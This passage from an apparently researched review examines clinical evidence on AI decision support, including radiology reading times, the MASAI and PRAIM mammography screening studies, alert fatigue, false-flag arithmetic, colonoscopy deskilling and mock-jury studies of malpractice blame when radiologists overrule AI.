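| Software found an abnormality | 18.4 | 18.6 | +0.2 |
| Outpatient clinic | 14.3 | 11.9 | −2.4 |
| Intensive care | 15.4 | 16.3 | +1.0 |

The saving came from X-rays on which the software found nothing, perhaps because that result let radiologists report a normal X-ray with more confidence. When the software marked a lesion, radiologists had to judge the mark and describe the finding. The differences for abnormal X-rays and for intensive care could easily be due to chance.

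Reading time rose with the abnormality score even when radiologists couldn't see the score, since diseased lungs take longer to describe. But it rose faster when they could see it, by 0.089 seconds per point compared with 0.064. A score of 90 rather than 0 was therefore associated with 8.0 extra seconds of reading time with AI and 5.8 without. The difference of about 2 seconds is as large as the time AI saved on a normal X-ray.

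Part of the overall saving comes from an easier mix of cases. The software found abnormalities on 37.4% of X-rays in the months with AI and 44.5% in the months without, possibly because radiologists could see the scores on their worklist and pick the easy ones. Weighting the time differences for normal and abnormal X-rays by each type's share of all X-rays in the study gives a saving of 1.2 seconds per X-ray instead of 1.5, or about 21 minutes per 1,000. This estimate may still be too high if radiologists also picked the easiest of the normal X-rays.

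An earlier multicentre study of health check-ups, which Shin and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern with the same software. The median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI. The increase came from normal X-rays, while abnormal ones took less time. Shin and colleagues suggest that differences in patients and changes in what the software detects and displays explain this. Neither explanation has much evidence, so a hospital can't assume that AI will speed up the reading of normal X-rays. Tests outside routine work can show much larger time savings. In another study they cite, six radiologists halved their average reading time, from 24 to 12 seconds, on a set of 228 X-rays.

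In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed much longer records from two hospitals in Beijing, covering 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists. The hospitals' software finds and measures lung nodules and drafts a report. The researchers compared the change in drafting time for chest scans with the change for scans the software did not handle, such as those of the head and abdomen. This comparison removes the effect of any general change in the department's speed.

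At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest reports took 0.9 minutes longer in the first year relative to other scans, a difference that could be due to chance. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, they took 0.8 minutes less in the first year and a further 1.8 minutes less in the second, while times for other scans hardly changed. The total saving was about 28%, and most of it appeared after a year of use, so an experiment lasting an afternoon could not have found it. But only one hospital had a second year of data, so it is unclear how often such a gain appears.

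The study's pooled result, an increase of 0.86 minutes, is misleading because the mix of hospitals changed. The published figures imply that before AI, chest reports took about 9 minutes at Anzhen and 6 at Tsinghua Changgung. Tsinghua Changgung supplied 79% of the chest reports written before the software was introduced, and Anzhen supplied 75% of those written afterwards, so the average would have risen even if the software had changed nothing. The statistical model adjusted for each hospital's general speed, but apparently not for chest reports being slower than other reports at one hospital and faster at the other.

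The drafted text may account for some of the time saved at Anzhen. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review in which only six studies reported efficiency, describes one where radiologists who started from AI-written draft reports took 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray instead of 34.2. That study's corresponding author worked for the software's developer. Still, a draft has an advantage over the text explanations that slowed doctors down in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, because it replaces writing that the radiologist would have to do anyway, while an explanation only adds reading.

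Few studies have examined a display in routine use that gives both a reason and a confidence score. *Artificial intelligence improves radiologist workflow and assessment of image quality accuracy* describes one at a single hospital. A banner told radiologists whether a CT or MRI scan was of good quality, named the main problem, such as motion, and gave a confidence score. The researchers compared the eight weeks before the banner was introduced with the eight weeks after and concluded that it helped. Because the banner showed all three pieces of information together, the study can't show whether the reason or the confidence score contributed anything. Judging whether a scan is blurred is also much easier than judging whether it shows cancer.

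### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce the number of readings comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software gave each exam in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

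Radiologists saw the score in the worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious spots, each with its own score, but radiologists first read the exam without the marks. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of exams, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The screen showed no reasons for the scores and no estimate of their uncertainty.

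*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for all the women in the trial. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with no significant difference in false positives.

The fall in readings follows almost entirely from the routing rule, which sent 92% of exams to one radiologist instead of two. It would have been nearly the same if the screen had shown no scores or marks. The researchers did not measure reading time, but in the first 80,000 women the AI group had 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, so radiologists in the AI group could have taken up to 1.8 times as long over each reading before the saving disappeared. At the 50 exams per hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is an extra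 57 seconds per reading. A score and a few marks seem very unlikely to add that much, so the procedure almost certainly saved time, though nobody knows how much.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams if they knew that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring exams if they knew that it was common there. This approach deliberately uses the effect of prevalence on human searchers instead of trying to remove it. The results are consistent with the idea but don't test it, because no group read under the same rule without seeing the scores. The researchers also warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

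Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report how many cancers surfaced between screening rounds over two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a decrease and an increase.

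Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11. The control group's next screening round would presumably have found many of the other 65, and a few might never have caused harm. Earlier detection can still help patients, but the benefit is probably smaller than the difference in sensitivity suggests.

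### Normal tags and late alerts in Germany

PRAIM, the German study that timed readings of exams tagged as normal, let radiologists choose whether to use AI. Its paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every exam, and each exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

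The viewer is in effect a three-zone uncertainty display that gives a prediction only when the model is confident. It tags more than half of all exams as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the exam to be clear. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The remaining exams get neither a tag nor an alert.

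After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The median reading took 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 for exams without a prediction and 99 for exams in the suspicious group. The tagged exams were probably easier anyway, and the researchers could not time readings outside the AI viewer, so these differences don't show that the tag saved time. The viewer also lists tagged exams separately so that they can be read quickly one after another. Tagged exams averaged 39 seconds, more than twice their median, so a minority of slow readings or interruptions took up much of the time.

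Radiologists were free to choose which viewer to use, and this skewed the comparison. Some read the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group contained more cancers. The researchers therefore changed their analysis to give most weight to exams that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. Their checks support the adjusted result, but it is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

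The study's counts also allow a rough check for complacency. In exams that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists in the control group could not see the AI's "normal" tag in the viewer they used for reporting. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. If the tag caused the gap, radiologists in the AI group missed about 16 cancers that they would otherwise have found.

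There are reasons to doubt that it did. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these exams to a consensus meeting, so the tag doesn't seem to have stopped them from questioning the software. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged exam might have switched to the other viewer for a better look, and the cancer would then have been counted in the control group. Only a randomised test could settle the question.

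MASAI changed the number of readers, the score and the marks together, and PRAIM introduced the tag and the alert together, so neither can isolate the effect of an explanation or an uncertainty display. AI can also improve screening when radiologists see none of its output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which radiologists read without the AI's results and exams with a high AI score went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

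### How people respond to repeated alerts

Radiologists in PRAIM saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have flagged a few. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women and could account for most of the study's gain in detection.

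The alerts also used reading time efficiently, because the software raised them on fewer than 1% of exams. The median reading took 69 seconds longer in the suspicious group than for exams without a prediction. If each alert added that much, all of them together added 43 hours, or about 13 minutes per cancer, not counting the consensus meetings. In contrast, reading the tagged exams took about 1,680 hours for 20 cancers, or 84 hours per cancer, even counting only one of the two radiologists.

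Most clinical warning systems are far less selective. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. In a 2020 systematic review, Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts, depending on the study. Overrides can be correct, and in the same review the share that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A doctor may rightly dismiss a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years, but still has to read it. In PRAIM, too, only follow-up can show whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

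Alert fatigue could arise because people have too much to process at once, or because they get used to an alert and stop noticing it. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder in a visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

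If the 30% applies directly to the acceptance rate, a clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit would accept 28% with two and about 20% with three. The records can't prove that the extra reminders caused the drop, because patients who trigger many reminders are also sicker and leave clinicians less time for each reminder. But the findings suggest that the number and repetition of alerts are more of a problem than months of exposure. That is encouraging, because designers can remove repeated alerts.

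An uncertainty flag is the same kind of alert if it interrupts a review to draw more attention to a case. A patient in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day, and if a pacemaker raises the model's uncertainty, the same flag will appear every day for the same harmless reason. A radiologist would soon learn to ignore the flag, and would then also ignore it when the cause was a collapsed lung.

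### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when the thing it looks for is rare. At a prevalence of π,

share of flags that are false = (1 − π)(1 − specificity) / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones, with 10,000 cases at each prevalence.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
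|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a reviewer who found its alarms very trustworthy in a laboratory test with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases would find them nearly always wrong in a screening programme.

The MASAI figures are similar. Radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 exams with a risk score of 10 and found none in the other 93%. The narrower flag for extra high risk covered 490 exams, 136 of them with cancer. This lowered the share without cancer to 72%, but the flag left out 72 of the 208 cancers. A stricter threshold makes flags more likely to be correct but leaves some cases that need attention unflagged.

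An uncertainty flag is meant to catch a different fault, an error by the AI, so the relevant prevalence is the AI's error rate. Suppose a flag catches 80% of errors and also marks 10% of correct predictions. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, the flag marks 800 errors and 900 correct predictions, so 53% of flags are false. If a better AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the flag marks 80 errors and 990 correct predictions, so 93% are false. A hospital that upgraded its AI but kept the old flag settings would therefore find that each flag was much less likely to be right. At a minute per flagged case, reviewers would spend about 2 minutes per flagged error with the old system and 13 with the new one.

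The developer could respond with a stricter flag that catches only 40% of the errors but marks just 1% of the correct predictions. With the better AI, it would mark 40 errors and 99 correct predictions, leaving 60 errors unmarked, compared with 20 for the sensitive flag. But if reviewers checked every rare flag and only three in ten of the frequent ones, the strict flag would lead them to 40 errors and the sensitive one to 24. The sensitive flag would lead them to more errors only if they checked more than half of its warnings. No study has measured how often reviewers heed uncertainty flags in daily use, and the override rates for drug alerts suggest that designers shouldn't assume they will check that many.

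Unnecessary flags may also create work outside the review itself. In colonoscopy, AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that this lengthens the inspection by 9 seconds, but that doctors remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Each removal may require a pathologist to examine the tissue.

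There seem to be no comparable published records from factories or airports of how often inspectors accept an AI's predictions or how that rate changes over months. Airports could produce them, since some baggage scanners already insert images of fictitious weapons to test screeners, but security agencies rarely publish detection rates. The best evidence on factory inspection is still the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which workers used heatmaps for less than an hour.

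### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

Years of working with AI might weaken the skills people need to notice its errors. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

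The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the doctors had used AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to exclude because nobody randomly assigned patients to the periods before and after. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a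 lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first. This suggests that something besides a loss of unaided skill changed, unless the AI itself hindered them. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also advises caution about the result but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

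| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The adjusted Polish result was a drop of 31%, which lies outside this range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Three experienced doctors found polyps more often afterwards, and three found them less often.

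The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish arrangement is probably more realistic for hospitals, since a department that has bought an AI system will usually work without it only when the software fails or is unavailable.

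One possible mechanism is that people look around less when software searches for them. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. If that habit carried over to examinations without AI, doctors would miss polyps at the edge of the picture. The habit would also make them less likely to notice a polyp that the AI had failed to mark.

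Learning with AI from the start need not have the same effect. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no measurable gain or loss once it was removed, after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally after both groups had started working independently. Those trained with AI did better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily outweigh the effect of the software.

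## Interviews, surveys and mock-jury studies

Interviews and surveys can show what radiologists want from a display and what irritates them about it, which hospital logs of reading times do not record. They can also show where people misunderstand a display. But they are poor evidence about errors and time, because people can like a display, or feel more confident with it, while working more slowly and missing more.

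### What radiologists ask for

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI specialists in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such software for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day.

The radiologists and AI specialists both regarded heatmaps and confidence levels as basic, but the radiologists differed on which mattered more. One cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level, while another said she trusted the system more when it showed its confidence. Some also wanted reasons, in text or pictures, and the AI specialists suggested short texts that resemble a radiology report.

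The radiologists also wanted an uncluttered screen, which is hard to combine with these requests. The one who said an explanation of the answer would make a real difference also warned against filling the screen with information. Another wanted the heatmap to show which lesion each patch belonged to, but a colleague found separate heatmaps for every small finding annoying.

Many participants wanted to see the AI's output only after forming their own opinion, for instance by switching the heatmap on and off. One AI specialist objected to even one extra click per case, because it adds up to 100 clicks over 100 cases. For a radiologist with 31 X-rays a day, switching the heatmap on and off would take 62 clicks, or about a minute at one second each. Looking at the heatmap probably takes longer. In a usability test that Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite, AI support added 14 seconds (33%) to the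 reporting time, largely because radiologists studied the heatmaps. The increase was not statistically significant, but it would amount to about 7 minutes a day for 31 X-rays. Radiologists in that test were also unsure which confidence values to take seriously.

The interviews are weak evidence that radiologists need heatmaps and confidence levels above all else, because the researchers' questions named both. The researchers also showed no example screen, so two people who asked for a heatmap may have had different designs in mind. They recruited only radiologists with at least three years' experience of the software, which excluded anyone who had tried it and given up.

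Other groups have different preferences. The doctors and students in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues liked text most and heatmaps least, so a hospital that surveyed its staff could choose either display, depending on whom it asked.

Complaints about specific faults may be more useful than general preferences. The radiologists said the software kept mistaking nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads for disease, and they wanted a quick way to report these mistakes. A developer can check such a complaint against the images and fix the fault without knowing which display people prefer.

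### Planners who misread the uncertainty

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) combined interviews with measurements to test a scheduling tool with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses. The tool forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they worked.

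Everyone used three versions of the forecast. The first was a plain line. The second added a shaded band, wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and a note on how to read it. The third also showed how accurate past forecasts had been. The researchers scored answers with the F1 measure, which is 1 if someone names exactly the right days and 0 if none of the named days is right.

| Forecast | Finding days that needed action (F1) | Finding the most uncertain absence forecasts (F1) | Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) |
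|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0.96 | | 5.00 |
| Line and band | 0.94 | 0.31 | 3.94 |
| Line, band and past accuracy | 0.94 | 0.50 | 4.44 |

Participants could tell which days needed a change to the schedule, but they often could not tell which forecasts were uncertain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the uncertainty band instead of its width, even after reading the note.

The band also lowered their confidence by about one point. They often couldn't identify the days that called for more caution, so the drop was not clearly a benefit. It also doesn't show that their decisions got worse, since they found the days that needed action about as well as before. Their confidence had no significant relation to their scores. The partial recovery with the third version may come from practice, because everyone used that version last.

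Even people who understood the uncertainty band did not always know how to act on it. One asked what use it was to her planning, while another said he would schedule spare staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues therefore suggest, but have not tested, expressing uncertainty as an action, such as a recommendation to plan a reserve. The zone label for mammograms similarly advised radiologists to rely on their own judgement in uncertain cases. An instruction needs less interpretation than a band, but someone has to decide in advance how much uncertainty justifies paying an extra nurse.

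### Explanations that people liked but hardly acted on

The same staff then judged two sets of six suggested changes to a shift plan, one with a short reason under each suggestion and one without. Of the 49 comments on explanations that the researchers classified, 32 were positive and 4 negative. Five people said the reasons made them more willing to follow the advice. However, participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was also nearly the same.

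The reasons did change where people looked. With reasons, participants spent about 14 seconds more on the advice and 20 seconds less on the shift plan, which they needed to check whether the advice made sense. The change in shares of viewing time was statistically significant, but the changes in seconds were less reliable. Average viewing times for the three parts of the screen added up to 162 seconds with reasons and 163 without. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons replaced checking and served mainly to reassure. That is plausible, but a good reason could also make it quicker to check the plan. The researchers counted accepted suggestions, which doesn't show whether people accepted the right ones.

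Three participants missed the reasons altogether, and others complained of too much text, although a typical reason was only a few words long. The researchers recommend a brief, prominent reason that people can open for more detail. This could save a lot of reading. If an explanation takes e seconds to read, opening it takes k seconds, and people open it in a share o of cases, hiding it saves time when

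o × (e + k) < e.

Text explanations added 6.8 seconds per case in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. If a click to open hidden text takes one second, hiding the text saves time unless people open it in more than 87% of cases. If they open it in one case out of five, it adds 26 minutes per 1,000 cases instead of 113. But people are most likely to open an explanation when they already have doubts, so a complacent reviewer would never see the explanation that might have exposed an error.

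In *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students' Perspectives*, Toh, Cai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 131 medical students in Singapore and China about different AI methods for cancer screening. The students also found the AI more usable with explanations and uncertainty estimates, but the researchers concluded that explanations need to be clinically relevant and uncertainty estimates need context. The need for context resembles the planners' complaint that they did not know what to do with the band.

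A favourable rating of this kind can't show that students would make better diagnoses. When Khanna and colleagues measured medical students' diagnoses, explanations improved them if the AI was right and made them worse if it was wrong. Students could sincerely call an explanation useful in both cases, because they don't know whether the AI is right.

### Blame for overruling a correct flag

Reviewers may also check an AI's output to protect themselves from lawsuits. Researchers study this risk with mock juries, in which members of the public read about an invented malpractice case and decide whether the doctor was at fault.

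In an early experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, according to HealthExec. In each scenario, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. One of the researchers said that people seemed to trust AI more than lawyers had expected when they assumed that rejecting unusual advice was the safest course (Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*). Every physician in the scenarios had received AI advice, so the experiment could not show whether having an AI raises or lowers a physician's legal risk.

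A team from Brown University and other institutions included a group without AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for two cases, a missed brain bleed (652 participants) and a missed lung cancer (682). The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
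|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed radiologists more for missing something if an AI had found it than if no AI was used. If the AI had also missed it, they blamed the radiologists about as much as if no AI was used, unless they learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it found nothing.

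Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain case. In the cancer case, it reduced blame by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, thinks people assume AI is infallible until someone gives them its error rate (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)).

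These error rates describe the AI in general, and the experiment did not tell participants how confident the AI had been about the particular scan. A saved confidence figure of 97% would presumably hurt the defense of a radiologist who had overruled the AI, while a figure of 52% might help it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, so a jury could also see a heatmap over the missed spot.

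*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, gives figures of 72.9% and 78.7%. These come from the 2025 experiment, so they do not independently confirm it.

### Two readings and less blame

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work affects blame. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with a brain bleed. In the case they read, the AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

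When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) found the same. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from these counts, of roughly 11 to 33 points. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier brain-bleed experiment.

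The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. The participants favored a careful procedure, so their verdicts aren't evidence that a second reading finds more bleeds. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers think a second reading should make radiologists more accurate by reducing automation bias, but they call this theoretical.

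It is also unclear which part of the procedure impressed people, because the second version included both an extra reading and an opinion formed before the AI's result appeared. If only the early opinion matters, a radiologist could record it and then recheck only the spots the AI marked. It is also unknown whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI misses the finding too (AJMC, 2026). Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, which could change any of these percentages.

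### How legal risk adds work

Double reading can't make an individual review faster than working unaided, because it adds a second look to a full reading without AI. If the second look took 5 seconds per chest X-ray, it would add 83 minutes per 1,000 X-rays, about four times the time AI saved in the Korean hospital.

Some radiologists may already work in the protective way, forming their own diagnosis from the X-ray before they consult the AI. Several in the Thai interviews said they do this and then return to the image to compare. One explained that she is finished if the AI has marked the area she was worried about, and investigates further if it has marked another. A rule requiring two readings would add little for these radiologists, but they have also given up the time they might save by looking at the AI's result first.

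Writing notes on AI findings also takes time. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a trade article, says that insurers expect doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with an AI. Chapagai and colleagues found 0.22 false flags per X-ray in Vietnam. At that rate, a doctor who took 20 seconds to explain rejecting each false flag would spend 73 minutes per 1,000 X-rays, not counting notes on correct flags.

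Bernstein also worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to avoid blame. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a radiologist considers only her own legal risk, and that ordering a scan has a small fixed cost to her. She orders one when

chance of disease > cost of ordering / (chance of losing the case × damages).

Suppose the hypothetical radiologist would order a scan at a 1% chance of disease without AI. When the AI has raised a flag, the chance of losing a lawsuit rises from 56.3% to 72.9%, which lowers her threshold to about 0.77%. Telling jurors the AI's error rate would bring the threshold back to roughly 1%, at least in the brain-bleed case. Real radiologists also care about their patients, and the mock-jury experiments did not measure how many scans radiologists order. However, over 52% of breast imaging specialists in a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*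 named lawsuits as a source of stress.

The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 to reduce this pressure, supporting laws that protect physicians who decline an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws could spare doctors some defensive notes and scans, but they could also weaken one reason to recheck cases the AI flags. In the German screening programme, second looks after an alert led to 204 cancer diagnoses.
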